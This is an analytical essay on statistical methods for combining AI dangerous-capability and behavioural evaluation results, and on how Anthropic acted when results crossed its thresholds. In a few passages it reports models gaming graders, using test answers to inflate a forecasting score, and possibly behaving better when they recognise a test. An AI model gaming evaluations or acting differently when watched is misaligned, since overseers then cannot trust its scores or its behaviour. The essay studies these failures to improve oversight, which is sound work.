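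A majority rule, which raises an alarm only when most evaluations cross their thresholds, almost never does so, even when a danger has made every evaluation six times as likely to cross. Anthropic used a majority differently in February 2026, when it gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same safeguards as Claude Opus 4.6 because Sonnet 4.6 had scored no higher on most of the automated evaluations. Opus 4.6 already had the stricter ASL-3 protections, which limited the harm from a mistake. But scoring no higher on most evaluations doesn't rule out scoring much higher on one of the others.

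A developer that doesn't know which kind of danger to expect can combine two rules, acting if any evaluation crosses the 0.25% cut-off or if at least four cross the 5% cut-off. This would produce false alarms in at most 6.5% of harmless releases and detect at least 89% of broad dangers and 57% of narrow ones.

These figures hold only if the evaluations are independent. If the 20 evaluations consisted of four groups of five, with identical results within each group, a false alarm in one group would satisfy the "at least 3" rule. That rule's false-alarm rate would rise from 7.5% to 19%, while the rate for the "any" rule would fall from 64% to 19%. A developer should therefore count crossings on several tests of one ability as a single crossing, or at least check how strongly the tests' results are correlated before choosing k.

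### Testing in a fixed order

Clinical trials often measure several outcomes, which researchers can rank in advance. They might test first whether a drug extends life, then whether it shortens hospital stays, then whether it reduces fatigue. They run each test at the full 5% significance level but stop at the first result that isn't significant. Statisticians call this gatekeeping.

The procedure needs no further correction because the researchers can't make any false claim without getting a false positive on the first outcome tested that the drug doesn't affect. The chance of that false positive is at most 5%.

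Gatekeeping is a bad way to raise safety alarms. If biology came first and cybersecurity second, a nonsignificant biology result would prevent the developer from acting on even an extreme cybersecurity result. If the narrow danger in the table were equally likely to affect any of the 20 evaluations, the rule would raise an alarm only 9% of the time.

*Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values* (Hartog and Lei, 2026) places several less rigid methods in one framework, the graphical approach. Each test starts with a share of the permitted error, and arrows between the tests determine where that share goes if the test succeeds. In the fallback procedure, the arrows form a chain. A successful test passes its share to the next one, but every later test keeps its own share even if the earlier ones fail. In Holm's procedure, each successful test divides its share equally among all the others.

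A strict order makes more sense when a developer wants to show that a model is safe. The developer can start with the most dangerous level, try to reject the hypothesis that the model has reached it, and move to the next level down only if it succeeds. If it can't rule out a level, it can stop and apply the safeguards for that level. The results for Claude Opus 4 fit this pattern, although Anthropic did not describe them as gatekeeping. Anthropic ruled out the higher level, ASL-4, which concerns help for state weapons programmes, but could not rule out ASL-3.

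### Screening, then confirming

Rerunning flagged evaluations performs well in the table because it puts the extra testing where it is most useful. When nothing is wrong, each evaluation has a 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% chance of crossing twice, so the chance that any of the 20 does is

1 − 0.9975^20 ≈ 4.9%

With screening and confirming, a harmless release needs one rerun on average, which adds 5% to the testing. The developer could instead double the size of all 20 evaluations and apply a Bonferroni correction. That would detect slightly more of either kind of danger, about 90%, but would add 100% to the testing.

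A larger rerun is better still. When a broad danger gives an evaluation only a 30% chance of crossing its threshold, a rerun of the same size also has only a 30% chance of confirming the problem. A rerun with four times as many trials confirms it 72% of the time. Across the suite, detection rises to 99% for broad dangers and 90% for narrow ones, with the same rate of false alarms. A harmless release would then need about 20% more testing.

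The rerun has to use new scenarios, because running the model again on the old ones removes only part of the chance variation in a score. If half of that variation comes from which scenarios the developer chose, a rerun on the same scenarios would confirm about 24% of false alarms, compared with 5% on new ones. The false-alarm rate for the whole suite would then be 22%.

A confirmation step can easily lose its independence, as happened in an Anthropic opinion survey about Opus 4.6. Anthropic asked 16 of its technical staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. Five answered that this was likely or already possible. Some of their other answers seemed inconsistent with this, so Anthropic contacted all five. It found that they had been thinking of an easier or different standard, or had become more pessimistic on reflection, and it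 reported the result as 0 of 16. The clarifications may well have been accurate, but Anthropic did not follow up in the same way with the 11 people who gave the reassuring answer, so the check could only lower the count.

The developer also needs to set the number of reruns in advance. If it reran an evaluation up to five times and dismissed the alarm after the first clean result, it would dismiss a real danger 41% of the time, even with a 90% chance of detecting it on each rerun.

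### Why the second result is usually smaller

When an evaluation crosses its threshold, a rerun will usually give a less alarming result because of regression to the mean, whether or not the problem is real. Evaluations cross their thresholds partly because of real effects and partly by chance, and the chance error does not carry over to new data.

In the earlier example with 400 trials per model, the true rate of false completion claims rises from 10% to 15%. The observed rises that reach statistical significance average about 6.6 percentage points, because smaller ones fall short of significance. A rerun shows a rise of five points on average. If the two models are equally prone to false claims, the significant rises still average about five points, but the average rise in a rerun is zero.

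Because the first score is inflated, a smaller result on the rerun is weak evidence that the first was a false alarm. Staff should compare the rerun with the size of effect that would worry them rather than with the first score.

The same effect can make a useless fix look successful. If a developer finds a high rate of deception, retrains the model and tests it again, the rate will probably be lower even if the retraining did nothing. To find out whether the retraining helped, the developer can test the old and new snapshots on the same fresh scenarios.

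### Testing as results arrive

A developer may not know how many trials it will have time to run. E-values, the betting-style measure of evidence described earlier, suit this case because staff can stop testing at any point.

Suppose the null hypothesis is that a model makes false completion claims in at most 10% of trials, and the alternative is that it does so in 15%. The e-value starts at 1. Each false claim multiplies it by 0.15/0.10 = 1.5, and each honest trial multiplies it by 0.85/0.90 ≈ 0.94. If the null hypothesis is true, the e-value has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20, however long the test continues. If 15% of trials produce false claims, the e-value will be about 12 after 200 trials and will pass 20 after about 245.

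In a suite of 20 evaluations, where the required value is 400, the test would take about 490 trials at the same rate of false claims.

Hartog and Lei prove that, with suitable e-values, this kind of guarantee extends to a family of tests. At a fixed error rate, an alarm remains valid even if the e-value later falls below the required level, so a developer cannot cancel it by collecting more data. When the number of trials is fixed and good p-values are available, e-values can have much less power, so they are most useful when the stopping time is uncertain.

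A rerun may also not finish before the release deadline, especially if it involves human trials, which are slow. Anthropic ran its uplift trials and red teaming (in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model) on an earlier snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 because they took longer. It relied on automated scores to judge that this snapshot performed as well as the released model.

The rule therefore has to cover alarms that are still unresolved at the deadline. If half of all reruns are unfinished and the developer treats those alarms as real, it will act after 41% of harmless releases and detect 91% of narrow dangers. Treating them as noise lowers those rates to 2.5% and 42%. Temporary safeguards are a reasonable default when they cause little disruption, because the developer can remove them once the rerun is complete.

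### Errors that repeat on a rerun

Reruns only reduce errors that come from chance. Suppose a faulty grader raises a harmless model's score by two standard errors. The evaluation will cross its 5% threshold 64% of the time, and so will a rerun of the same size. A rerun with four times as many trials halves the standard error, so the grader's error becomes four standard errors and the rerun crosses the threshold 99% of the time.

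Faults of this kind have affected published evaluations. In two versions of a task on speeding up code, Anthropic found that recent models often broke the rules, partly because its software kept prompting them to do more. The grader accepted the resulting speedups, so the scores were spuriously high. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic used Claude to compare results across models and found grading failures and other technical faults. It argued that these probably didn't change the overall picture because it ran 30 trials per evaluation and usually reported the highest score. Reporting the highest score compensates for faults that lower scores, as long as one valid success remains, but a single spurious success among the 30 trials can inflate the result.

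Rerunning an evaluation also doesn't correct scores inflated by leaked answers. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes models reaching very high scores on computational biology tasks by finding answers in the literature or recalling them from training, though the tasks were meant to test long reasoning and tool use. Sonnet 4.6 appeared to beat the threshold on a forecasting task in two trials, but Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and found that the model had used the test answers to train or select its forecasting system.

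A model that recognises tests creates the opposite problem, because it may behave well only when it believes it is being tested. In *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, Mowshowitz worries that the model's awareness of being tested could explain much of the improvement in its safety results, but concludes that it probably wasn't the main cause, since the model also improved in situations it could not have distinguished from real use. Running more trials of a test the model recognises would only give a more precise estimate of how it behaves when tested.

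To find these errors, a developer has to test in a different way. It can read the transcripts, have people regrade a sample, or measure the same ability with an evaluation that somebody else designed. A sensible confirmation step includes at least one of these checks along with the fresh data.

### Leaving the decision to named people

Transcripts and grading faults are hard to fit into a formula, which is a good reason to involve human judgement. One team at Anthropic tested Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 and wrote a report, which a second team criticised. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's safety policy, then chose the safeguards. By November 2025 Anthropic stated explicitly that crossing an individual threshold did not determine the decision by itself, and that these two people would consider "the totality of the evidence".

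People reviewing the results can notice that five threshold crossings come from one faulty grader, or that a single crossing matters more than ten improvements elsewhere. But nobody knows how often their judgment raises false alarms or misses dangers. Two groups might reach different conclusions from the same scores, and the people deciding may also be responsible for the company's revenue.

Gekker and colleagues recommend agreeing on thresholds while designing the evaluations, because disputes do more damage once the results are in. They also want thresholds clear enough for experts to agree on whether a model has crossed them. Thresholds like these leave room for human judgement if the written rule sets the default. Decision-makers could then override an alarm, but would have to give a reason and name the evidence that changed their minds. Over several releases, others could check how often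 they overrode alarms and in which direction.

### The same rules inside a single evaluation

Many evaluations combine several results before determining whether a threshold has been crossed, so a rule for the whole suite often combines the results of smaller rules. Anthropic's cards contain nearly every type of rule.

| Evaluation | What counts as a crossing | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAB-Bench subset | Human level on all 4 tasks | Opus 4 | 3 of 4 |
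| Bioweapons knowledge | Expert level on at least 27 of 33 questions | Opus 4 | 17 of 33 |
| Difficult software problems | More than half of 45 solved, on average | Opus 4.6 | 21.2 of 45 |
| Virology protocol trial | More than twice the control group's score, or fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of 18 | Opus 4.5 | 1.97 times; 5.8 failures |
| Creative biology trial | A significant gain, and some participants fully succeeding | Opus 4.6 | About twice the score; no plan broadly judged likely to succeed |

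In the virology protocol trial, either of two results would have been enough, and Opus 4.5 narrowly missed one of them. For the next model, Anthropic consulted experts and lowered the failure limit from 4.5 to 1.8 because it thought the stricter limit better reflected the obstacles people would face in practice. Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, which is above both limits.

Sometimes the cards don't state the rule. One set of computational biology evaluations has six tasks, each with its own lower threshold. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 each crossed three of the thresholds, and Anthropic treated Sonnet 4.6 as not crossing overall. Opus 4.6 crossed all six, and Anthropic counted that as crossing overall. These outcomes are consistent with a rule that requires four, five or all six.

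Under the LAB-Bench rule, one weak skill was enough to keep Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 from crossing the threshold. Opus 4.5 did not cross it in November 2025 either, because its 0.69 on interpreting figures was below human level, although it scored above human level on understanding protocols (0.91), DNA sequences (0.85) and cloning (0.76).

The rule would make sense if a dangerous user needed the model to supply all four skills. But a person working with the model could interpret the figures, since people are better at that task. The rule resembles clearing a model because it passed any one of several safety tests, which makes false assurance more likely. It had little practical effect because all three models received ASL-3 safeguards anyway. In February 2026, Anthropic left the LAB-Bench subset out of its list of weapons evaluations, explaining that it had omitted saturated tests that could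 no longer show either safety or danger.

### How "at least one" became "all ten"

The DNA-screening test described earlier, which uses ten pathogens, has changed more. The cards give these rules and results:

| Date of card | Lower level | Higher level | Pathogens with a full success |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Evades at least one screening method and meets most assembly criteria | At least one pathogen, evading multiple methods | Opus 4: none |
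| September and November 2025 | Same | Same | Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5: none |
| February 2026 | All ten pathogens on at least one method | At least one pathogen on all methods | Opus 4.6: 5; Opus 4.5: 4; Sonnet 4.6: 3 |
| September 2026 | All ten pathogens on at least one method | All ten pathogens on all methods | Mythos 5.1: 1 |

Anthropic gives no reason for either change where it sets out the new levels. One possible reason for the second is that, under the February levels, a model that evaded every method for a single pathogen would have reached the higher level without reaching the lower one. Requiring all ten pathogens at both levels fixed this, but making the lower level easier would have fixed it too.

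The results are hard to compare across cards. The number of grading criteria fell from six to five between May and September 2025, and evading "multiple" methods is a different requirement from evading one or all. In November 2025 Anthropic wrote that no model had fully succeeded, yet in February 2026 it credited Opus 4.5, one of the models in the November test, with four successes out of ten. Either the scoring had changed or the later count used an easier definition of success. Opus 4.5 would have crossed the original threshold if any of those four designs evaded multiple methods, but the cards don't report whether any did.

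The February cards are also inconsistent about what counts as crossing a threshold. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6, which had five successes, crossed or met every ASL-3 threshold except this one. It also reports that Sonnet 4.6, which had three, was above the threshold on all three ASL-3 evaluations, including this one. At least one of these summaries is wrong, unless Sonnet 4.6 evaded more methods on a single pathogen than Opus 4.6 did.

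The lower score for Mythos 5.1 is weak evidence of a decline. With only ten pathogens per model, a gap between five successes and one has a p-value of about 0.14. Anthropic also doubts the grader, which may reject valid designs and pass ones that wouldn't work.

Under an "at least one" rule, a grader that wrongly passed 5% of useless designs would give a model with no ability a 40% chance of at least one success across the ten pathogens. But an attacker may need only one pathogen, so a rule that requires all ten could miss a serious danger. Having an expert check each apparent success would address the grading errors without requiring more successes. Anthropic instead intends to drop the test from future cards because it increasingly doubts that the scores show whether a design would work.

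## When many small shifts point the same way

Counting only the results that cross a threshold leaves out every smaller shift. Suppose a new model scores worse than its predecessor on 41 of the 60 metrics in a behavioural audit, but no single change is large enough to pass a correction for multiple comparisons. A developer that tests one metric at a time will find no significant change, even though an unchanged model should score worse on only about 30 metrics.

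A count of 41 is typical when every metric has worsened by half a standard error. If each model has 400 trials per metric and the behaviour occurs in 10% of them, half a standard error is a rise of about one percentage point. An uncorrected test would flag each rise about 7% of the time, and a Bonferroni correction for 60 tests would lower that rate to about 0.2%. The developer has to test all the metrics together to find the shift.

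### Testing the whole set at once

The sign test counts how many metrics got worse, regardless of how much. If nothing has changed and the metrics are independent, each one is as likely to get worse as to get better, and the probability that 41 or more out of 60 get worse is about 0.3%.

Stouffer's method also uses the size of each change. It converts each one-sided p-value into a number of standard errors, z, then adds these up and divides by the square root of the number of tests, k:

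z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_k) / √k

Suppose 20 evaluations each have a one-sided p-value of 0.15. Each result is 1.04 standard errors in the worrying direction, so none is significant on its own. The combined z is 20 × 1.04/√20 = 4.6, and a value that high would occur by chance about twice in a million times.

Fisher's method adds up the logarithms of the p-values instead. Fisher proposed it in 1932 because sometimes few or no results are significant, yet the p-values seem too low on the whole (quoted in Viechtbauer and Cinar, 2022, *The poolr Package for Combining Independent and Dependent p Values*). For k p-values, the statistic is −2 × Σ ln(p), which follows a chi-square distribution with 2k degrees of freedom if nothing has changed. Twenty p-values of 0.15 give a combined p-value of about 0.0005. This is less extreme than Stouffer's result because logarithms give the most weight to very small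 p-values, and there are none here.

Higher criticism is designed for a few real effects hidden among many tests. Donoho and Jin (2015), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, trace it to a story by the statistician John Tukey. A young scientist runs 250 tests, finds 11 that are significant at the 5% level and gets excited, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey's score compares the share of significant results among N tests with the share expected by chance:

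HC = √N × (share significant at α − α) / √(α(1 − α))

Here the score is −0.43, and Tukey treated a score of 2 or more as significant. Donoho and Jin calculate the score at every α up to a limit, often one half, and take the highest value. Trying so many cut-offs inflates the score, so they find its critical value by simulation. At the 5% level, the critical value is 4.77 for 1,000 tests and about the same for 60.

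The methods are sensitive to different patterns. The table covers 60 independent metrics with chance errors spread evenly around their true values, and its middle columns give combined p-values.

| Pattern | Bonferroni | Sign test | Stouffer | Fisher | Higher criticism (alarm above 4.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 worsen by half a standard error | No alarm | 0.003 | 0.00005 | 0.0002 | 3.4 |
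| Five have p = 0.008, the rest are unchanged | No alarm | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 7.4 |
| One has p = 0.0001, the rest are unchanged | Alarm | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 12.8 |

Stouffer's method is best at detecting a faint, general decline and can hardly detect a single severe one. Higher criticism has the opposite strength and weakness, but Donoho and Jin often recommend a version that leaves out p-values below 1/N, where the score is erratic, and that version would also miss the single severe decline.

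The sign test and Stouffer's method also let improvements cancel regressions. If 30 metrics got worse by two standard errors and the other 30 improved by the same amount, both methods would show no change.

All these methods test the joint null hypothesis that no metric has changed, so an alarm doesn't show which metrics did. The model may not be the cause, since a change to the judge or the test software between the two runs could shift most of the scores in the same direction. A developer can narrow down which metrics changed by testing groups of related ones. If all eight of the audit's metrics on misleading users got worse, the sign test would give a p-value of 0.4%, or 2.7% after a Bonferroni correction for the audit's seven groups.

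### How correlation changes the result

The 0.3% and the z of 4.6 both assume independent metrics, but the audit's 60 metrics share a judge and transcripts.

For the sign test, let each metric count as 1 if it got worse and 0 if it didn't. The total for 60 independent metrics has a variance of 60 × ¼ = 15. If every pair has a correlation of ρ, the variance becomes

15 × (1 + 59ρ)

With ρ at 0.1, the variance is 103.5 and the standard deviation rises from 3.9 to 10.2. An unchanged model would then do worse on 41 or more metrics about 15% of the time. (The ρ here is the correlation between the worse-or-better outcomes. If the underlying scores have a correlation of 0.1, the figure is about 11%.)

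The sum in Stouffer's method has a variance of k + k(k − 1)ρ. For the 20 evaluations, a correlation of 0.3 raises the variance from 20 to 134, and the combined z falls from 4.6 to 1.8. The p-value is about 0.04, which is significant at the one-sided 5% level but not at the 2.5% false-alarm rate used so far.

Sixty metrics form 1,770 pairs, so an average correlation of only 0.03 between the outcomes is enough to raise the sign test's p-value above 5%. For the 20 evaluations, the p-value stays below 5% until the correlation reaches about 0.37.

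A developer with the score for every scenario can allow for correlation without estimating ρ by reusing the label-swapping method described earlier and counting how many metrics get worse after each shuffle. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which at least 41 metrics get worse. Viechtbauer and Cinar also describe adjustments that need only the p-values and a table of correlations. Strube's method extends Stouffer's using the variance formula above, and Brown's method extends Fisher's.

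A reader with only the averages in a system card can still calculate how much correlation between metrics would explain the pattern. If 41 of 60 metrics got worse, very little correlation is needed, so the count alone is weak evidence that the model declined.

### Partial pooling

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, want to replace corrections altogether. They rarely believe that a true effect is exactly zero, so they worry less about false positives than about getting an effect's direction or size badly wrong. They would move the estimates themselves, whereas standard corrections leave each estimate where it is and widen the interval around it.

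They use a hierarchical model, which treats the true effects as draws from a common distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ_θ. The model estimates both from the data. If one metric shows a change of y with standard error σ_y, its new estimate is a weighted average:

(μ/σ_θ² + y/σ_y²) / (1/σ_θ² + 1/σ_y²)

This is called partial pooling, or shrinkage. Noisy results move much further towards the mean than precise ones, and estimates move further when the true effects seem similar to one another. If all 60 metrics worsened by half a standard error, the general decline would appear in μ, and the model would estimate a small decline for each metric.

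Gelman and colleagues give the example of coaching for the SAT, an American university admissions test, at eight schools. School A had the largest estimated gain, 28 points with a standard error of 15. The gains seemed to differ little between schools, so the hierarchical model shrank School A's estimate to 11 points. Gelman and colleagues then simulated 1,000 sets of eight schools whose true gains had a standard deviation of 5 points. Ordinary tests found at least one significant difference between schools in 47% of the simulations, and only 63% of the significant differences had the right direction. The hierarchical model found at least one in 5% of the simulations, and 89% of its significant differences had the right direction.

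Shrinkage doesn't always make an analysis more cautious. When applied to the mathematics scores of US states, it identified more differences with confidence than a false discovery rate correction did, because the true differences between states are large.

Shrinkage can hide an isolated problem, which is a danger in safety testing. Suppose the true changes in a suite of 20 evaluations normally have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of half a standard error, and one evaluation comes out four standard errors worse. A Bonferroni correction would flag it easily. A hierarchical model with a normal distribution would shrink the estimated change to 0.8 standard errors and give a 0.4% chance that the true change exceeds two standard errors.

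The problem is the normal distribution, under which a very large change is almost impossible. If we instead assume that one change in 20 comes from a much wider distribution, with a standard deviation of three standard errors, the estimate is 3.1 and the chance is about 80%. The choice of distribution therefore matters more than the data, and a developer should choose the distribution before seeing the results.

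Gelman and colleagues also accept that pooling makes sense mainly when nobody has reason to expect one effect to be larger than another, as when eight schools offer the same coaching. They consider outcomes from disparate domains harder to model, although they point out that standard corrections also treat every comparison alike. Pooling a virology score with a warmth score would be hard to justify.

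### What medicine does with hundreds of side effects

Drug trials have faced this problem for decades. Researchers record every adverse event, meaning any medical problem that occurs after treatment, whether or not the treatment caused it. One trial can produce several hundred kinds of adverse event that nobody specified in advance (de Abreu Nunes, Hooper and colleagues, 2024, *Statistical methods leveraging the hierarchical structure of adverse events for signal detection*). The trial is usually too small to test any of them well.

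A much-used example is a trial of a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. It compared 148 young children who received the combined vaccine with 132 who received the chickenpox vaccine separately. Grieve's *Applied Bayesian Approaches in Safety and Pharmacovigilance* lists all 40 kinds of adverse event, across eight body systems. Four differences were significant at the 5% level before correction, all in the worrying direction. None remained significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction over all 40, and the strongest, irritability, had an adjusted p-value of 0.10.

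Of the 40 events, 31 were more frequent with the combined vaccine. If the events were independent, this would happen by chance about once in 3,000 trials. But they are not independent, since a child with a cold may also have a cough and a fever. An average correlation of 0.08 between events would raise the p-value to 5%.

Mehrotra and Heyse, statisticians at the drug company Merck, proposed the double false discovery rate method for such data in 2004. According to *c212.DFDR*, Carragher's help page for statistical software, the method applies Benjamini–Hochberg to the body systems, then to all the events in the systems that pass. If each system is represented by its smallest p-value and both steps use a 5% limit, only the system with irritability, crying and insomnia passes, and the method flags irritability.

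A body system with many events has more chances of a small p-value, so applying a 5% threshold twice doesn't guarantee a false discovery rate of 5%. JMP, a maker of statistical software, explains that the 2004 method relied on simulations to control the rate, and that a later version avoids simulations by applying the adjustment three times. Adjusting within each body system first would leave irritability just short of significance, at about 0.06.

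Berry and Berry published a Bayesian alternative in the same year. Their model has three levels: patients, kinds of event within a body system, and body systems. It gives each event some probability of being unrelated to the vaccine, and otherwise draws its effect from a distribution shared by all events in its body system. The distributions for the body systems are also related, so data from one system affect the estimates for others, though less directly.

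| Event | Combined vaccine (148) | Comparison group (132) | p-value | Probability that the vaccine increases it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irritability | 75 | 43 | 0.0025 | 0.98 |
| Rash | 13 | 3 | 0.021 | 0.58 |
| Diarrhoea | 24 | 10 | 0.029 | 0.52 |
| Fatigue | 57 | 40 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Measles-like rash | 8 | 1 | 0.039 | 0.33 |

The evidence for rash lost much of its strength because the results for other skin problems were inconsistent. Fatigue moved ahead of the measles-like rash despite a far weaker p-value, because fever, malaise and infections in its group shifted in the same direction. Grieve also shows a version of the model that doesn't allow an effect of exactly zero, and in that version all five events have a probability above 0.95. A developer using this method for AI would therefore have to decide whether "no change at all" is realistic, which it often isn't for a newly trained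 model.

In *A Comparison of Some Methods for Detection of Safety Signals*, Carragher (2015) simulated 500 trials with 450 patients in each group. The treatment made nine of the 45 kinds of event more common, including all seven in one body system.

| Method | Real effects found, out of 4,500 | False flags, out of 18,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 4,374 | 682 |
| Bonferroni | 3,258 | 12 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 4,022 | 114 |
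| Double false discovery rate | 4,317 | 72 |
| Berry and Berry | 4,303 | 9 |

The methods that used body systems found nearly as many real effects as uncorrected tests, with far fewer false flags. The simulation favored them because most of the real effects were in one system. Carragher found smaller differences between methods when the data had no such groups. The 95% cut-off for the Bayesian model was arbitrary.

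De Abreu Nunes and colleagues found 18 methods of this general kind but little evidence that anyone uses them in practice. They warn that the results depend on how researchers group the events, and that grouping weakens a signal that appears in only one event in the group. Fifteen of the methods use only totals for each event, so they can't account for several events occurring in the same patient.

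### How far the comparison with AI goes

An audit metric resembles an adverse event in several ways. Developers measure many behaviours without a specific hypothesis about each, their tests often have low power, and a flag leads to further investigation rather than a verdict.

Drug safety researchers also have a way to protect isolated dangers from shrinkage. They sort adverse events into three tiers: those they specified in advance, those they collect routinely, and rare, serious ones that experts examine individually. Berry and Berry's model and the double false discovery rate are meant only for the second tier. For an AI developer, the first tier would include tests of weapons capabilities. The second would include most audit metrics and would be the only tier pooled. For the third, staff would read the transcript of any rare, serious incident.

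The comparison with drug safety is weakest in how the groups are chosen. Side effects are grouped by body system, and doctors often know which organs a drug is likely to affect, whereas a developer has to judge which behaviours belong under "misleading users". A model might more often claim falsely to have finished tasks without becoming any less honest about its sources, and pooling the two measures would then understate the increase in false claims. The developer could check past releases to see which metrics tend to change together before deciding which to pool.

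Patients don't choose their side effects, so it is reasonable to estimate a drug's overall burden of harm. But someone who wants to misuse a model will look for the one harmful task it does well, and its average performance on the other tasks is no protection. Developers can rerun most automated evaluations within days, while researchers would need a new trial to confirm a suspected side effect. Developers therefore have less need to settle a doubtful result by statistical modelling alone.

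### Composite scores

Averaging all the metrics gives the single safety score that many readers want, but it has much the same strengths and weaknesses as Stouffer's method. Chance errors partly cancel, so a general decline stands out, but a severe regression on one metric can go unnoticed. If a model improves by one point on 19 metrics and gets worse by 15 points on the twentieth, its average still rises by 0.2 points.

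The result also depends on which tests are in the suite. One biology test makes up 5% of an average over 20 tests and 1.7% of an average over 60, although the danger it measures is the same. When Lin and Lin listed some benchmarks in a capability ranking several times with identical scores, models moved by an average of 1.95 places under equal weighting. Giving less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions reduced this to 0.63 places.

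That weighting can fail when developers report different benchmarks. If five similar benchmarks split one share of the weight and a model has a score on only one, that ability counts for too little in its total. Lin and Lin fix this by calculating the weights separately for each model, from the benchmarks reported for it. Their method prevents repeated tests from dominating a score, but it can't determine how much a rise in fraud should count against a fall in rudeness.

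A developer that publishes a composite should therefore show the largest single regression beside it and keep tests of catastrophic capabilities out of the average. It can also test for both patterns by splitting the permitted 5% error equally between a test of the whole set and a Bonferroni correction over the 60 metrics. For a metric whose test has 80% power on its own, the split lowers the power after correction from 29% to 23%, but it adds a chance of detecting a general decline that the individual tests would almost certainly miss.

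## What developers did when results crossed thresholds

A developer can combine its evaluation results in many ways, but the method matters only if the developer acts on the combined result. Companies publish safety frameworks that describe which results they will act on. Anthropic's framework has moved away from fixed tests since 2025, and its system cards record what the company did each time a result crossed a threshold during that period.

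### How the frameworks combine results

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in its May 2025 version, allowed the company to deploy a model if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds that called for stronger protections, or if it had passed a threshold and those protections were already in place. The first condition puts the burden of proof on anyone claiming that the model is safe, because a model close to a threshold fails the condition even if nobody has shown that it crossed. The protections were grouped into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), such as ASL-3, and Anthropic used rule-out and rule-in evaluations to decide which level a model needed.

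Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The July 2026 version still describes dangerous capabilities but doesn't list the tests that decide whether a model has them. Anthropic says it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" about those tests. It asks instead for "a strong argument" that a developer's models will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. Anthropic acknowledges that companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and it would prefer third parties to judge the arguments.

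The new policy also separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not commit to following unilaterally. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, takes the view in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that honesty about constraints is better than commitments nobody will keep. But GovAI worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

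Anthropic now publishes its overall judgement in periodic risk reports, which GovAI notes still rely largely on self-reporting. The August *Risk Report* (2026) bases a single misalignment rating on eight claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. A test result can change the rating only by weakening one of these claims. This limits the damage from a flawed test, but a worrying result may also have little effect if other evidence supports the same claim.

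Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI counts a model as reaching the Critical capability level in cybersecurity if it meets at least one of two written conditions, which describe abilities rather than scores. Google DeepMind typically makes an "inability" argument, which Shah and colleagues explained needs evidence good enough to rule out danger.

### Biology and autonomy in the Claude Opus 4 release

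In May 2025 Anthropic handled two sets of worrying results for Claude Opus 4 in opposite ways.

In biology, Opus 4 scored 0.83 on the first long virology task, above the 0.80 threshold. It scored 0.72 on the second, below the threshold but well above 0.50, the score below which Anthropic would have ruled the capability out. The uplift trial's result was also too close to be conclusive. Several outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 behaved qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. Anthropic could not rule out that the model needed ASL-3 safeguards, so it activated them as a "precautionary, provisional action".

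The autonomy results were mixed. Opus 4 solved an average of 16.6 of 42 difficult software problems, below the threshold of half. But both Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 crossed the threshold on a test of removing duplicates from a dataset, which required reaching a set quality in more than 20% of trials. Opus 4 did so in 15 of 46 trials and Sonnet 4 in 8 of 29. Anthropic declared that test saturated and concluded that performance was below the threshold on most of the autonomy evaluations.

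Could the two crossings have been chance? If a model's true rate is exactly 20%, the probability of at least 15 successes in 46 trials is

Σ C(46, j) × 0.2^j × 0.8^(46 − j), summed from j = 15 to j = 46, or about 3%

| Model | Trials above the set quality | 95% interval for the true rate | Chance of at least this many if the true rate is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 15 of 46 (33%) | 19.5% to 48% | 3% |
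| Sonnet 4 | 8 of 29 (28%) | 13% to 47% | 21% |

Chance is a possible but weak explanation for the Opus 4 result. The interval just includes 20%, and the card covers nine automated autonomy evaluations. If each had a 3% chance of a crossing like this one, the chance of at least one would be 24%. But Anthropic had set the threshold for this test in advance, so the 3% figure is more relevant. For Sonnet 4, chance is a plausible explanation. However, its eight successes fit a true rate of 35% about as well as 20%, so they are not evidence that the model was below the threshold.

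Anthropic attributed the result to a saturated test rather than to chance. Models normally score near the top of a saturated evaluation, but two thirds of Opus 4's trials fell short of the set quality level, so the test could still have separated Opus 4 from a stronger model. Opus 4 had instead crossed the danger threshold. A rule-out evaluation has no further use once models cross that threshold, but saying so only restates that the test did not rule the capability out.

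In biology, failing to rule out danger was enough for Anthropic to apply stronger safeguards. In autonomy, Anthropic let the other tests outweigh such a failure, which is close to a majority rule and, like majority rules, almost never raises an alarm. Some of the difference is reasonable, because several kinds of evidence agreed in biology, whereas in autonomy the test of difficult software problems pointed the other way. But Anthropic effectively treated danger as the null hypothesis in biology and safety as the null hypothesis in autonomy, and readers have to compare the two chapters to notice this.

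### Running out of usable tests

By November 2025, models had saturated most of the automated autonomy evaluations. Anthropic's conclusion about Claude Opus 4.5 depended heavily on a survey of its own staff. Anthropic counted the result as reassuring if most respondents thought the model could not automate a junior researcher's job and most estimated that it made them less than three times as productive.

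One outside critic objected that a survey could meet this standard even if there were a large chance that the model had crossed the threshold. If a quarter of the staff believed that the model could do a junior researcher's job, that would be strong evidence that it might. The objection seems right, because a vote is a poor way to settle the factual question of whether a model can do a job. One person who has learned how to get good work from a model may know more about what it can do than ten people who haven't.

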